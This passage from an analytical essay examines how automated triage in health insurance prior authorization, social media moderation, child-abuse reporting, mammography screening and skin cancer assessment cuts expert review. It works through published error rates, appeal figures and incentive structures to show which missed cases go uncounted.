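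Human sign-off may also involve very little review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that software at Cigna, another large insurer, flagged claims in which the test or treatment didn't match an accepted diagnosis, and that company doctors then denied them in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Reading each file for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours.

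Cigna replied that the process speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests and takes place after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care. This differs from prior authorization because the default outcome is an unpaid bill. Even so, a doctor formally made each decision. An insurer could use the same method before treatment and truthfully say that a doctor had signed each denial. A commissioner who relies on human review should therefore ask how long the reviews take and how often reviewers disagree with the software.

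### How many denials were wrong

Appeals offer some evidence of how often insurers deny care that patients need. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the denials that were appealed.

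The 95% is easy to misread. A June 2026 letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) describes it as a share of denied requests, when it is a share of the denials that somebody appealed. For every 1,000 denials, the figures work out like this:

| Outcome | Number | Was the denial wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appealed and overturned | 171 | Yes, if an overturned denial was wrong |
| Appealed and upheld | 9 | No, if an upheld denial was right |
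| Not appealed | 820 | Unknown |

If all 820 denials in the bottom row were correct, 171 of the 1,000 denials were wrong, or 17%. If all 820 were wrong, the total is 991, or 99%. The appeals data can't narrow this range. If one in ten of the unappealed denials was wrong, the total would be about 25%, and if half were, about 58%.

People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the true figure lower than 95%. But whether someone appeals also depends on how ill they are, whether a relative can help and whether the hospital has staff to do the paperwork. An 85-year-old who has just had a stroke may accept a denial that a healthier patient would appeal.

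The range is narrower as a share of all requests. Out of 10,000 requests, the insurers denied 1,200, and between about 205 and 1,189 of those denials were wrong. The insurer's first decision can be treated as a test for who needs a nursing facility, with denial as the default outcome. If every patient the insurers approved did need the facility, the test's sensitivity was between 88% and 98%.

The lower limit of 17% also depends on the assumption that an overturned denial was wrong when the insurer made it. A hospital may have left a therapist's report out of the original request and supplied it on appeal. The reviewer's first decision would then have been reasonable, although the patient still needed the care and had to wait for it. A better request form would prevent some of these denials.

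Auditors can avoid the problem of missing appeals by reading the denied files themselves. The inspector general did this in an earlier study, which the subcommittee's staff describe. The 2022 study examined a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019 and found that 13% of them met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should have approved them. This estimate covers denials whether or not anyone appealed, so it is more useful than an overturn rate alone.

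The 13% is consistent with the lower limit of 17% because the audit covered all types of care five years earlier, and it identified post-acute stays as one of the areas where wrongful denials were most likely. The 13% shouldn't be applied to nursing facilities in 2024, and the 95% doesn't show that nearly all denials there are wrong. An audit of a few hundred unappealed nursing-facility denials would be enough to replace the range of 17% to 99% with a fairly narrow one.

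Insurers' denial rates for nursing facilities ranged from 0.4% to 23%, which suggests that they don't all apply the coverage rules in the same way. naviHealth, which handled half the requests, denied 14%, compared with 11% at insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. HHS OIG doesn't attribute naviHealth's higher denial rate to nH Predict, and naviHealth's patients may have differed from the others.

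In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote that the company had reversed 99.7% of the nursing-facility denials that people appealed. They also noted that its denial rate for these facilities, which had risen from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, had changed little by June 2024, when it was 12.9%.

An insurer could lower its overturn rate without helping most of the people it wrongly denies. In December 2022 and January 2023, UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to lead to an appeal. They said the purpose was to make the correct decision early, partly by collecting better information, which would benefit patients. But suppose an insurer identified exactly the 171 denials in the table that it would later overturn, and approved those requests at the start. It would then deny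 829 requests, receive nine appeals and uphold all nine denials. Its overturn rate would fall from 95% to zero, but the 820 patients who don't appeal would be no better off.

CVS also planned a model to predict appeals but never put it into use. If such models become common, regulators will learn less from overturn rates.

### Paying contractors from the savings

Traditional Medicare, unlike Medicare Advantage, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026, it began a six-year pilot of prior authorization, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI and clinicians to review requests for services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Doctors can skip the request, but a contractor will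 then review the claim before Medicare pays it.

WISeR aims to reduce spending on unnecessary care. It adds to reviewers' work rather than reducing it, because few of the services it covers needed prior authorization before. It is relevant here because its contractors are paid much like the invented company described earlier, which earned £60 for each referral it avoided.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from the federal agency that runs Medicare, sets out the payment for each denied request:

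payment = B × (1 − d) × 25% × m

B is what Medicare typically spends when a patient in that area gets the service. The discount, d, is the share of claims for the service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in that state in 2025. It is meant to keep contractors from earning money for savings that Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier, m, is 100% if the contractor's quality score is 85 or higher, 95% if it is from 60 to 84, and 90% if it is lower.

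Suppose a service typically costs Medicare $1,000 and the discount is 10%. A contractor with a good score then earns $225 for a denial ($1,000 × 0.9 × 0.25), and one with the worst possible score earns $202.50. An approval earns nothing, and the contractor pays for the review either way.

The quality multiplier is too weak to outweigh the reward for denying more requests. A contractor with the top quality score and 1,000 payable denials earns $225,000. If it denied requests more freely and ended up with 1,200 payable denials and the lowest score, it would earn $243,000. An increase of about 11% in payable denials is enough to make up for falling from the top score to the lowest.

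CMS has other safeguards. A contractor isn't paid if the provider resubmits the request within 120 days and succeeds, and it must return the money if a later appeal succeeds. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a licensed clinician must review every denial, and CMS audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a contractor for poor performance. CMS also pays only once per patient for each service, however often the provider resubmits, while the contractor bears the cost of every review. CMS argues this encourages contractors to get the first decision right.

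These rules discourage denials that a provider is likely to challenge, since the contractor would do extra work and lose the $225. They do less to discourage wrong denials that nobody challenges, because the contractor earns as much from them as from correct ones. If providers contested WISeR denials as rarely and as successfully as nursing-facility denials, a contractor would keep the payment for 83% of them, or about $187 per denial on average. The real average is probably lower, because resubmitting a request is easier than appealing. Audits matter most for uncontested wrong denials, because nothing else reveals them.

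Medicare had other ways to pay for this work. It reimburses the regional contractors that normally process its claims for the cost of their reviews, according to a Senate record reproduced by congress.wiki (2026). It has also tried paying auditors a share of what they saved. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) writes that those contingency fees led to denials and a large backlog of appeals, and warns that WISeR could do the same.

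### What has happened under WISeR so far

Use of the targeted services fell quickly in the six pilot states, according to researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota who compared those states with the rest of the country (summarised in Brown University School of Public Health, *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than trends elsewhere would predict, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap was largest in the first three months and then narrowed.

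Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, points out that services outside the pilot didn't change significantly, so a general fall in treatment is unlikely to explain the fall in injections. He also notes that the data included patients outside Medicare, so the effect on patients in the pilot may have been larger than the overall fall. If pilot patients normally received half of the injections, and nothing changed for everyone else, a 15% fall overall would mean a 30% fall among pilot patients.

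The study can't separate the effect of the contractors' pay from the effect of having to ask permission. Some doctors may have stopped ordering injections they thought were hard to justify, and others may have given up because of the paperwork. Some treatments may only have been delayed, which would help explain why the gap narrowed. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said the researchers couldn't yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary.

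The pilot certainly had delays. The digital-rights group EFF sued for government records on it and found that one request had gone unanswered for 83 days, although contractors are supposed to respond within three. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS wrote to four of the six contractors in the first three months about backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable patterns of denial. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two.

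A delay harms the patient whether or not the contractor meant it to save money. The contractors mostly blamed the rushed start. Genzeon, which had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter in New Jersey, took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Arizona's contractor said its problems were technical and hadn't affected clinical reviews. As Hanson notes, the letters don't establish that anyone lost care they needed.

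Denials varied widely between contractors. Two of them together denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of these, Virtix, denied more than it approved. In Texas, by contrast, PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62% of requests were approved on first submission, rising to 84% after physician review. More than half of the requests not approved at first were therefore approved eventually, which suggests that the physicians there did not simply confirm denials. Medicare Advantage insurers approve more than 92% of requests at least in part, but one would expect a lower rate from a programme that targets services with a history of overuse.

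Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS about a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was. This was the safer choice for patients, and Innovaccer gave up the payments it could have earned from denials. The choice could also help researchers, because if Innovaccer did approve everything for a time and injections in Ohio still fell during those weeks, denials can't have caused the fall, and the burden of requesting approval becomes a more likely explanation.

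## What automated content moderation shows

Insurers say that their software approves requests by itself but never denies them, whereas social media moderation software both removes posts and leaves them up, often without a reviewer seeing them. Saving reviewers' time can therefore lead to both wrongful removals and missed violations, and the platforms' own reports contain evidence of both.

### How a platform sorts posts

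A classifier (a program trained on examples that people have labelled) or a language model gives each post a score that estimates how likely it is to break the platform's rules. If the score is very high, the software acts on its own, usually by removing the post. If the score falls in a middle band, a human reviewer decides. Posts that score lower stay up without human review unless a user reports them.

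Human reviewers catch many false alarms in the middle band. According to *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (YouTube, 2020), they clear millions of videos each quarter that YouTube's software flagged. Their decisions also train the software, so cutting reviewers may make its scores less accurate.

An invented example shows what happens when the band narrows. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 posts a day and always decide correctly.

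| Score | Posts | Break the rules | Don't break the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% to 95% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 20% to 60% | 5,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 |

With all reviewers at work, the platform removes 5,500 of these posts and makes no errors. If half the reviewers leave, it can check only one row. If it removes the whole top row automatically and reviews the bottom one, 6,500 posts come down, 1,000 of them wrongly. If it leaves the whole bottom row up and reviews the top one, 4,000 posts come down, and 1,500 that break the rules stay up. Both choices save 5,000 reviews, but the first increases removals and the second reduces them.

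Platforms mostly enforce their own terms, so removing a lawful post is an error only if the post didn't break those terms. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms.

### When the reviewers went home

In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent most of their reviewers home because of the pandemic. YouTube says it faced the same choice as in the example. It could limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could check, or "cast a wider net" and accept that some harmless videos would come down. It chose the second option. The counts come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020).

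| YouTube | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

As with the insurers' denials, the reversal rate for appealed removals can't be applied to the rest. At least 1.4% of all removals were wrong, and the true share could be far higher. But people appealed about 3% of removals in both quarters, so the doubling of the reversal rate probably reflects a real loss of accuracy. YouTube had also stopped issuing strikes (penalties against a channel) for most videos removed without human review, which gave their owners less reason to appeal.

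YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy when moderating for violent extremism and child safety. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

At Instagram, by contrast, some counts fell. The Next Web (2020) reported that Instagram acted on 1.3 million pieces of suicide and self-injury content in the first quarter and 275,000 in the second, a fall of 79%. Action on content that sexually exploits or endangers children fell by about half. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, explained that Facebook, which owns Instagram, relied heavily on people to review this material and to improve the software that finds copies of it. He added that Facebook had still prioritised the most harmful posts.

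The count more likely fell because reviewers were absent than because people posted less of this material. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) gave a figure of 1.3 million again for the third quarter, when suicide and self-injury was among the areas with priority for human review. The absence of reviewers may have left up about a million posts that Instagram would normally have acted on.

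Facebook's own figures are weaker evidence. Its count for suicide and self-injury fell from 1.7 million to 911,000, but it had already fallen from 5 million to 1.7 million the quarter before, as Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) noted. The company later corrected some of its Facebook counts for this category.

Tubefilter's claim that YouTube removed too much and Facebook too little is too simple. In the same quarter, the number of hate speech posts Facebook acted on rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million. Rosen attributed the rise to better detection software, which had expanded into more languages, so the shortage of reviewers can't fully explain it.

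### Why one shortage produced opposite errors

The threshold calculation from earlier needs a second edge here, since the software can make a mistake by removing a post as well as by leaving it up. Let H be the harm of leaving up a post that breaks the rules, W the harm of removing one that doesn't, and c the full cost of a review, including the capacity cost. If the post has a probability p of breaking the rules, leaving it up costs pH on average and removing it costs (1 − p)W. A review by someone who is always right is worthwhile only if it costs less than either. The middle band should therefore run from

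c/H to 1 − c/W

If H is £20, W is £10 and a review costs £1, the band runs from 5% to 90%. If a shortage raises the cost of a review to £4, the band narrows to 20–60%. Both edges move inwards, so even a platform that weighs the two harms fairly will make more errors of both kinds.

Without reviewers, the software should remove a post when p is above W/(W + H), which is 33% here. For a video that recruits people to a violent group, H might be £190, which would lower the cut-off to 5%. At that cut-off, the software could remove up to 19 harmless videos for each harmful one. YouTube may therefore have been right to accept lower accuracy on extremism and child safety, although its figures can't show whether it chose the right cut-off.

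The same reasoning doesn't explain Instagram's fall in removals, which seems to have come more from a reduced ability to detect harmful posts than from a choice of threshold. Posts that encourage suicide do great harm, so a shortage of reviewers should have pushed the company towards removing more of them, provided its software could identify them. But someone describing their recovery from self-harm may use much the same words and pictures as someone encouraging it, and Facebook depended on people both to judge such posts and to help the software find them.

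The shortage also made errors harder to count. Facebook couldn't always offer appeals that spring, and for two types of content it stopped calculating prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking material. A company that knows it will be short of reviewers should reserve a few for measurement, because its error rates are most likely to change during the shortage.

### Replacing reviewers with language models

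Platforms are now reducing their reviewers on purpose, whereas the 2020 shortage was an accident. Meta (2026), Facebook's parent company, announced in March that it would rely less on outside contractors and deploy more advanced AI over the next few years. By June, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review, according to a Financial Times report relayed in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). For certain types of content, Meta plans to have AI handle nine in ten requests by the end of the year. These figures are shares of the review work, not of the staff, but some teams have lost half or two-thirds of their people, according to employees quoted in the Guardian and by Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*.

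Drecksler (2026) reports in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* that TikTok has 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them without human review.

These changes shift the middle band from human reviewers to a language model more than they narrow it. As in learning to defer, whether that causes more errors depends on how well the model performs compared with the person it replaces.

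Platforms have good reasons to send fewer posts to human reviewers. Users of Facebook and Instagram produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content a quarter, and looking at 100 billion of them for ten seconds each would take more than half a million full-time reviewers. The work also exposes reviewers to violence and abuse all day, and Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks it wants AI to take over. A harmful post may gather views while it waits for review. Software can also combine signals that look harmless separately. In one of Meta's tests, AI detected an account takeover from the combination of a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile.

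Meta also reports that its software caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The company told the Guardian that, across its latest tests, the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). If reviewers caught 800 of every 1,000 rule-breaking posts, a 10% improvement would bring that to 880 and cut the misses from 200 to 120. Sending those posts to people instead would leave more harmful material up.

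But both figures are averages, and employees told the Guardian that the AI often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and takes down posts it shouldn't. Meta's averages could be accurate even if the AI does worse in languages such as Latvian. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a study by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, counts 2,961 Spanish-speaking moderators at Facebook and Instagram, but only three who speak Estonian, two who speak Latvian and one who speaks Maltese. Each review uses a much larger share of the available moderators' time in those languages, so if there are more errors, rationing of human review might be part of the reason. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, but it would have to publish error rates by language to show that they work equally well in all of them.

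Meta's training data may also have gaps. According to heise online, the company trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Posts that nobody complained about don't produce such decisions, so this part of the data contains little information about harmful posts that stayed up unnoticed.

The Financial Times's sources said that Meta's main motive is to help pay for its investments in AI, which Meta denies. Some insiders also consider the rollout too fast and the performance measures inadequate, which Meta rejects. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to switch to AI only where the AI has consistently beaten the existing system in every test. That rule is sound if the tests include posts below the middle band, which no reviewer would have looked at.

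### What the published error rates leave out

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rates of their automated moderation. TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct, according to Social Media Today. It removed about 112 million pieces of content in that period, 93.8% of them without human review, so a 2.4% error rate would mean about 2.5 million wrong removals. For the first half of the year, TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy on 27.8 million removals. Accuracy may have fallen, but the two figures may not measure the same thing, because the number of removals quadrupled and the reports moved to a new standard format.

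Meta publishes a worldwide figure that it calls precision, the share of its removals and other actions that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June, so roughly one action in 11 or 12 was wrong. When Meta introduced the measure in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both can be true because the 0.1% is a share of all posts, and most posts are never at risk of removal. Including so many easy cases makes errors look rare, a weakness shared by the 99.5% negative predictive value in the first example.

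Meta estimates precision by checking samples of the content it acted on (*Precision*, 2025). These samples can't include a threat that the software left up. Meta could therefore raise its precision by removing only the most obvious violations, even if it missed many others.

Something like this may have happened in 2025. In January, Meta announced steps to allow more speech and concentrated its automated searches on illegal and severe content. For lesser violations, searching less has much the same effect as raising the score needed for removal. By August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%. The Danish study cites an analysis by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% over the year. A platform that acts on a quarter as many posts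 will make fewer wrongful removals even if its decisions are no more accurate.

It is harder to tell whether more harmful material stayed up. Meta reported that prevalence remained consistent for most types of content, which is some evidence that removing less didn't expose users to much more of it. Prevalence is the closest thing the platforms publish to a non-referral audit, since it estimates how often people see rule-breaking posts that the software has left up. But because it counts views, a gory video with a million views counts a million times as much as a threat that only its target reads, although the threat may do more harm.

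Measured prevalence also depends on who labels the sample. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta attributed to better training of labellers. On Facebook, it fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. This fall could be the best evidence so far that automation reduces missed cases, because prevalence measures what users saw. However, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) had said in March that AI would help measure prevalence from the next reports on. If similar models both moderate the posts and label the sample, they may miss the same posts, and those misses won't appear in the figures. People should label at least part of the sample without seeing the model's decision.

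Here too, a reversal can reveal a mistake only if someone appeals. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed in the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act. These appeals concern action against a user's own content or account, so they don't cover harmful posts that platforms left up.

An independent body that does look at both kinds of error is Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms out of court. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives these results for the year to March 2026, measured against the platforms' own rules:

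| Platform's decision | Disputes where the centre saw the content | Overturned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left the post up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Removed the post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended the account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

People who take a dispute this far tend to have a strong case, so the platforms' ordinary error rates will be much lower. But the top row covers more than 1,300 posts that someone had complained about and the centre thought broke the rules. None of them would lower a platform's precision. The centre also ruled for the user in 7,378 other disputes because it never received the content. Including those would raise its overall overturn rate from 59% to 88%, but they don't show that the platforms made more mistakes.

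The Danish study found another possible sign of missed cases. In the second half of 2025, Facebook took 9 actions for every 100 pieces of content that EU users reported as illegal. It took only 3 for every 100 reported by trusted flaggers, which are organisations with a recognised role in reporting illegal content, while TikTok took 62. Facebook may receive weaker reports or count them differently, but someone should review a sample of the trusted flagger reports that led to no action.

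### Reports that nobody at the platform has viewed

Handling child sexual abuse material takes scarce experts outside the platform as well as the platform's own reviewers. American platforms report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports on to police. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025, or about 28,000 a day. More than 2 million concerned photos and videos that people had shared or reshared. Over 660,000 concerned inappropriate contact with children, including some cases in which a child seemed to be in imminent danger.

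Software can recognise a copy of a known image, and the platform can then report it without anyone there opening the file. This saves the platform's reviewers time, but hotline staff or police may have to check the files instead. Suppose the software flags 100,000 files a month, of which 60,000 are illegal. The platform's reviewers would need about 1,700 hours to check them all at a minute each. If the platform skips this step, the hotline receives 40,000 extra reports of legal files, which take its analysts about 6,700 hours at ten minutes each.

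The platform pays for its own reviewers' time but not for the hotline analysts' time, so it is in the same position as the operator in the earlier table who pays nothing for the expert. If it also risks a penalty for failing to report, it has a strong incentive to send doubtful files to the hotline. The platform then refers too few cases to its own reviewers and, by the same decision, too many to the hotline. A child in danger may wait longer for help because the report about them is in the same queue as the doubtful files.

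The law can add to the work that police take on when platforms skip human review. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that an investigator needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had matched to known images, because no Google employee had opened them. Where that ruling applies, police may have to apply for a warrant because the platform saved a minute by not having an employee open the file.

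Meta's figures don't measure how often this happens. They don't include how many of the 2.6 million reports a person at the company had viewed, or how many turned out to contain illegal material. The quarterly total rose from just over 2 million, which could reflect more abuse, better detection or a lower threshold.

Meta says people will keep a key role in reports to law enforcement. Viewing every report for one minute would take about 43,000 hours a quarter, or just under 90 full-time staff, which a company of Meta's size could afford. The stronger objection to viewing every report is that staff would spend their days looking at child abuse, much of it in images a colleague had already confirmed. Software could reasonably handle exact copies while people check new images and conversations, where a mistake is more likely and a child may still be in danger. Each report should then state whether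 anyone has opened the file, so the hotline knows which ones still need checking.

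## Cancer screening: cutting expert workload while counting missed cases

Triage services, insurers and platforms rarely know how many cases their systems have missed, but researchers in Sweden counted missed cancers when they tested AI in breast cancer screening on about 106,000 women. Their results are the best evidence that a system can save a lot of experts' time without missing more cases.

### Sending most scans to one radiologist

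Sweden invites eligible women for a mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts) every 1.5 to 2 years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and two radiologists normally read each scan. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) describes a trial at four sites in the south-west of the country. Half the women, chosen at random, had the usual two readings. For the other half, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on scans scoring 8 or more.

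Health Imaging's *AI reduces radiologists’ mammography screen-reading workload by 44%* reports that, among the first 80,000 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the other. Every scan still had to be read by someone, so the software could hardly have cut the work by more than half. By default, one radiologist read each low-scoring scan, so a wrong score didn't by itself cause a cancer to be missed.

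*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* looked back at 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and a similar AI score put 880 of them in the top band. If nobody had read the scans scoring 9 or less, the programme would have missed the other 69, or 7%. A service could instead leave only scans scoring 1 to 5 unread, an option the Swedish trial didn't test. Those scores covered 58% of the cancer-free scans and only 15 of the 949 cancers, so this would save a lot of reading and miss fairly few cancers.

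Software and radiologists also tend to miss different cancers. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared AI with the first radiologist to read each of 249,402 Danish screenings. The AI was set to match the radiologists' specificity. It flagged 1,156 of the cancers found at screening, and the radiologists flagged 1,252. But the AI flagged 117 cancers that were found only later, compared with 39 for the radiologists. The totals are almost equal (1,273 and 1,291), so replacing one with the other would barely change the number of cancers flagged, while using both could catch cancers that either would miss alone.

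### Cancers found between screenings

An interval cancer is one that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. The woman may have found a lump herself. These cancers show up whether or not anyone thought the original scan looked suspicious, so they are useful for counting misses.

Some interval cancers grow after the scan, so not all of them are misses. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 429 women with interval cancers and sort the scans by whether they showed no sign of cancer, minimal signs or a cancer the first readers should have seen. A randomised trial can compare two methods without this step, since tumours that grow after the scan should be about equally common in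 both groups.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The cancer counts below are calculated from their published rates.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
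| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The gain in sensitivity comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening, and only slightly from the fall in interval cancers. That makes it harder to interpret, because two large random groups should have had about the same number of cancers, but doctors found about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the 65 extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening without AI, and finding those early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm. Leaving out all 65 lowers sensitivity with AI to about 77%, which is still no worse than the 73.8% for two radiologists. It's also reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless.

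The interval cancer rate avoids this problem, because finding harmless cancers doesn't lower it. Gommers and colleagues made it the trial's main outcome. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set amount, called the margin. The researchers set the margin at 20%, so the AI would pass if the top of the confidence interval was less than 20% above the interval-cancer rate for two radiologists. It was 18% above, so the AI passed. A 20% rise would have meant one more interval cancer for about every 2,800 women screened. Whether that is acceptable in return for nearly halving the reading is a value judgment, which the protocol made explicit.

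This test is much harder to pass than one that only requires finding no difference. A small study nearly always fails to find a difference, even when there is one. If this trial had been half the size and found the same rates, the top of the interval would have been about 34%, and the AI would have failed.

The researchers also planned a safety check after 80,000 women had enrolled. A sharp fall in detection at that point would have been an early warning, long before they could count interval cancers. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, radiologists had by then found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

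The trial does not show how much of the benefit came from the sorting, because the software also marked suspicious areas, and those marks might account for many of the extra cancers found. A service that bought only the sorting might do less well.

### Discharging patients without a dermatologist

In England, an AI system called DERM can remove the expert from some skin cancer checks. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reports that DERM is going live in all 18 NHS trusts in the South East from autumn 2026, and that 25 trusts in England already use it. After a GP refers a patient urgently, staff use a smartphone with a magnifying lens to photograph the suspicious mole or other lesion. If DERM classes the lesion as benign, the NHS can discharge the patient without a dermatologist seeing the photograph. A dermatologist reviews all other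 cases.

England is short of consultant dermatologists. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from the body that assesses new technology for the NHS, cites a 2021 count of 659 consultants and 159 vacancies. It also says that only 6% of these urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer. DERM's maker, Skin Analytics, expects to free about 27,000 consultant appointments a year in the South East.

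The company says that DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and is right about 99.5% of the time when it rules cancer out. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, who all work for the company, gives figures of this kind for lesions assessed between December 2023 and November 2025. The paper's sensitivity rates imply that DERM called about 217 of 9,643 cancers benign, including about 59 of 1,889 melanomas, the most dangerous common type of skin cancer.

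Doctors did find those 217 cancers, because a dermatologist checked every lesion in the study, including the ones DERM would have discharged. The researchers needed those checks to calculate how many cancers DERM would miss by itself. A hospital that drops the dermatologist's check loses its backup for catching the cancers DERM misses and its main way of counting them. Skin Analytics (2024) announced that it would remove the check at Chelsea and Westminster, one of the early sites, saying the technology had proved safe.

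Even with the check, the count of missed cancers is incomplete. If DERM and the dermatologist both mistook a melanoma for a harmless mole, and nobody did a biopsy, the case would count as a correct discharge. Also, 26,183 of the 116,419 lesions had no confirmed outcome. If just over 1% of those were cancers that DERM had called benign, and the rest were harmless, its sensitivity would be 95% instead of 98%.

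In an earlier study, *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, Thomas and colleagues (2023) looked for patients whom two NHS trusts had discharged after a DERM assessment and who later returned to the same service with cancer in the same lesion. They found none, but their count would miss patients who had moved away, gone to another hospital or not yet noticed a change. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) noted in a commentary that the company had modified the algorithm partway through the study. In their *Response*, Thomas and colleagues accepted that criticism about missing outcomes was partly correct, since they had 14,500 patients but only 8,500 lesions with a confirmed result, though they didn't think it substantially undermined their findings.

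In their independent evidence review for NICE, *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral*, Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026) estimate that DERM could discharge about half of patients by itself, and that about 1% of all patients would be discharged with a malignant lesion. Most of these lesions would be basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread. The studies left out 16% to 27% of lesions, such as those under hair or tattoos, which probably made DERM look more accurate than it is. Walton and colleagues conclude that the likelihood of missed cases "cannot be inferred from the partial data currently available".

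If each of the 27,000 freed appointments in the South East represents one discharged patient, the company's 99.5% figure implies that about 135 people a year are sent home with skin cancer. Walton and colleagues estimate that about 2% of discharged patients have a malignant lesion, which would be about 540 people a year. Their estimate is based on older versions of DERM, so the true number may be nearer 135, but nobody has yet followed up enough discharged patients to say.

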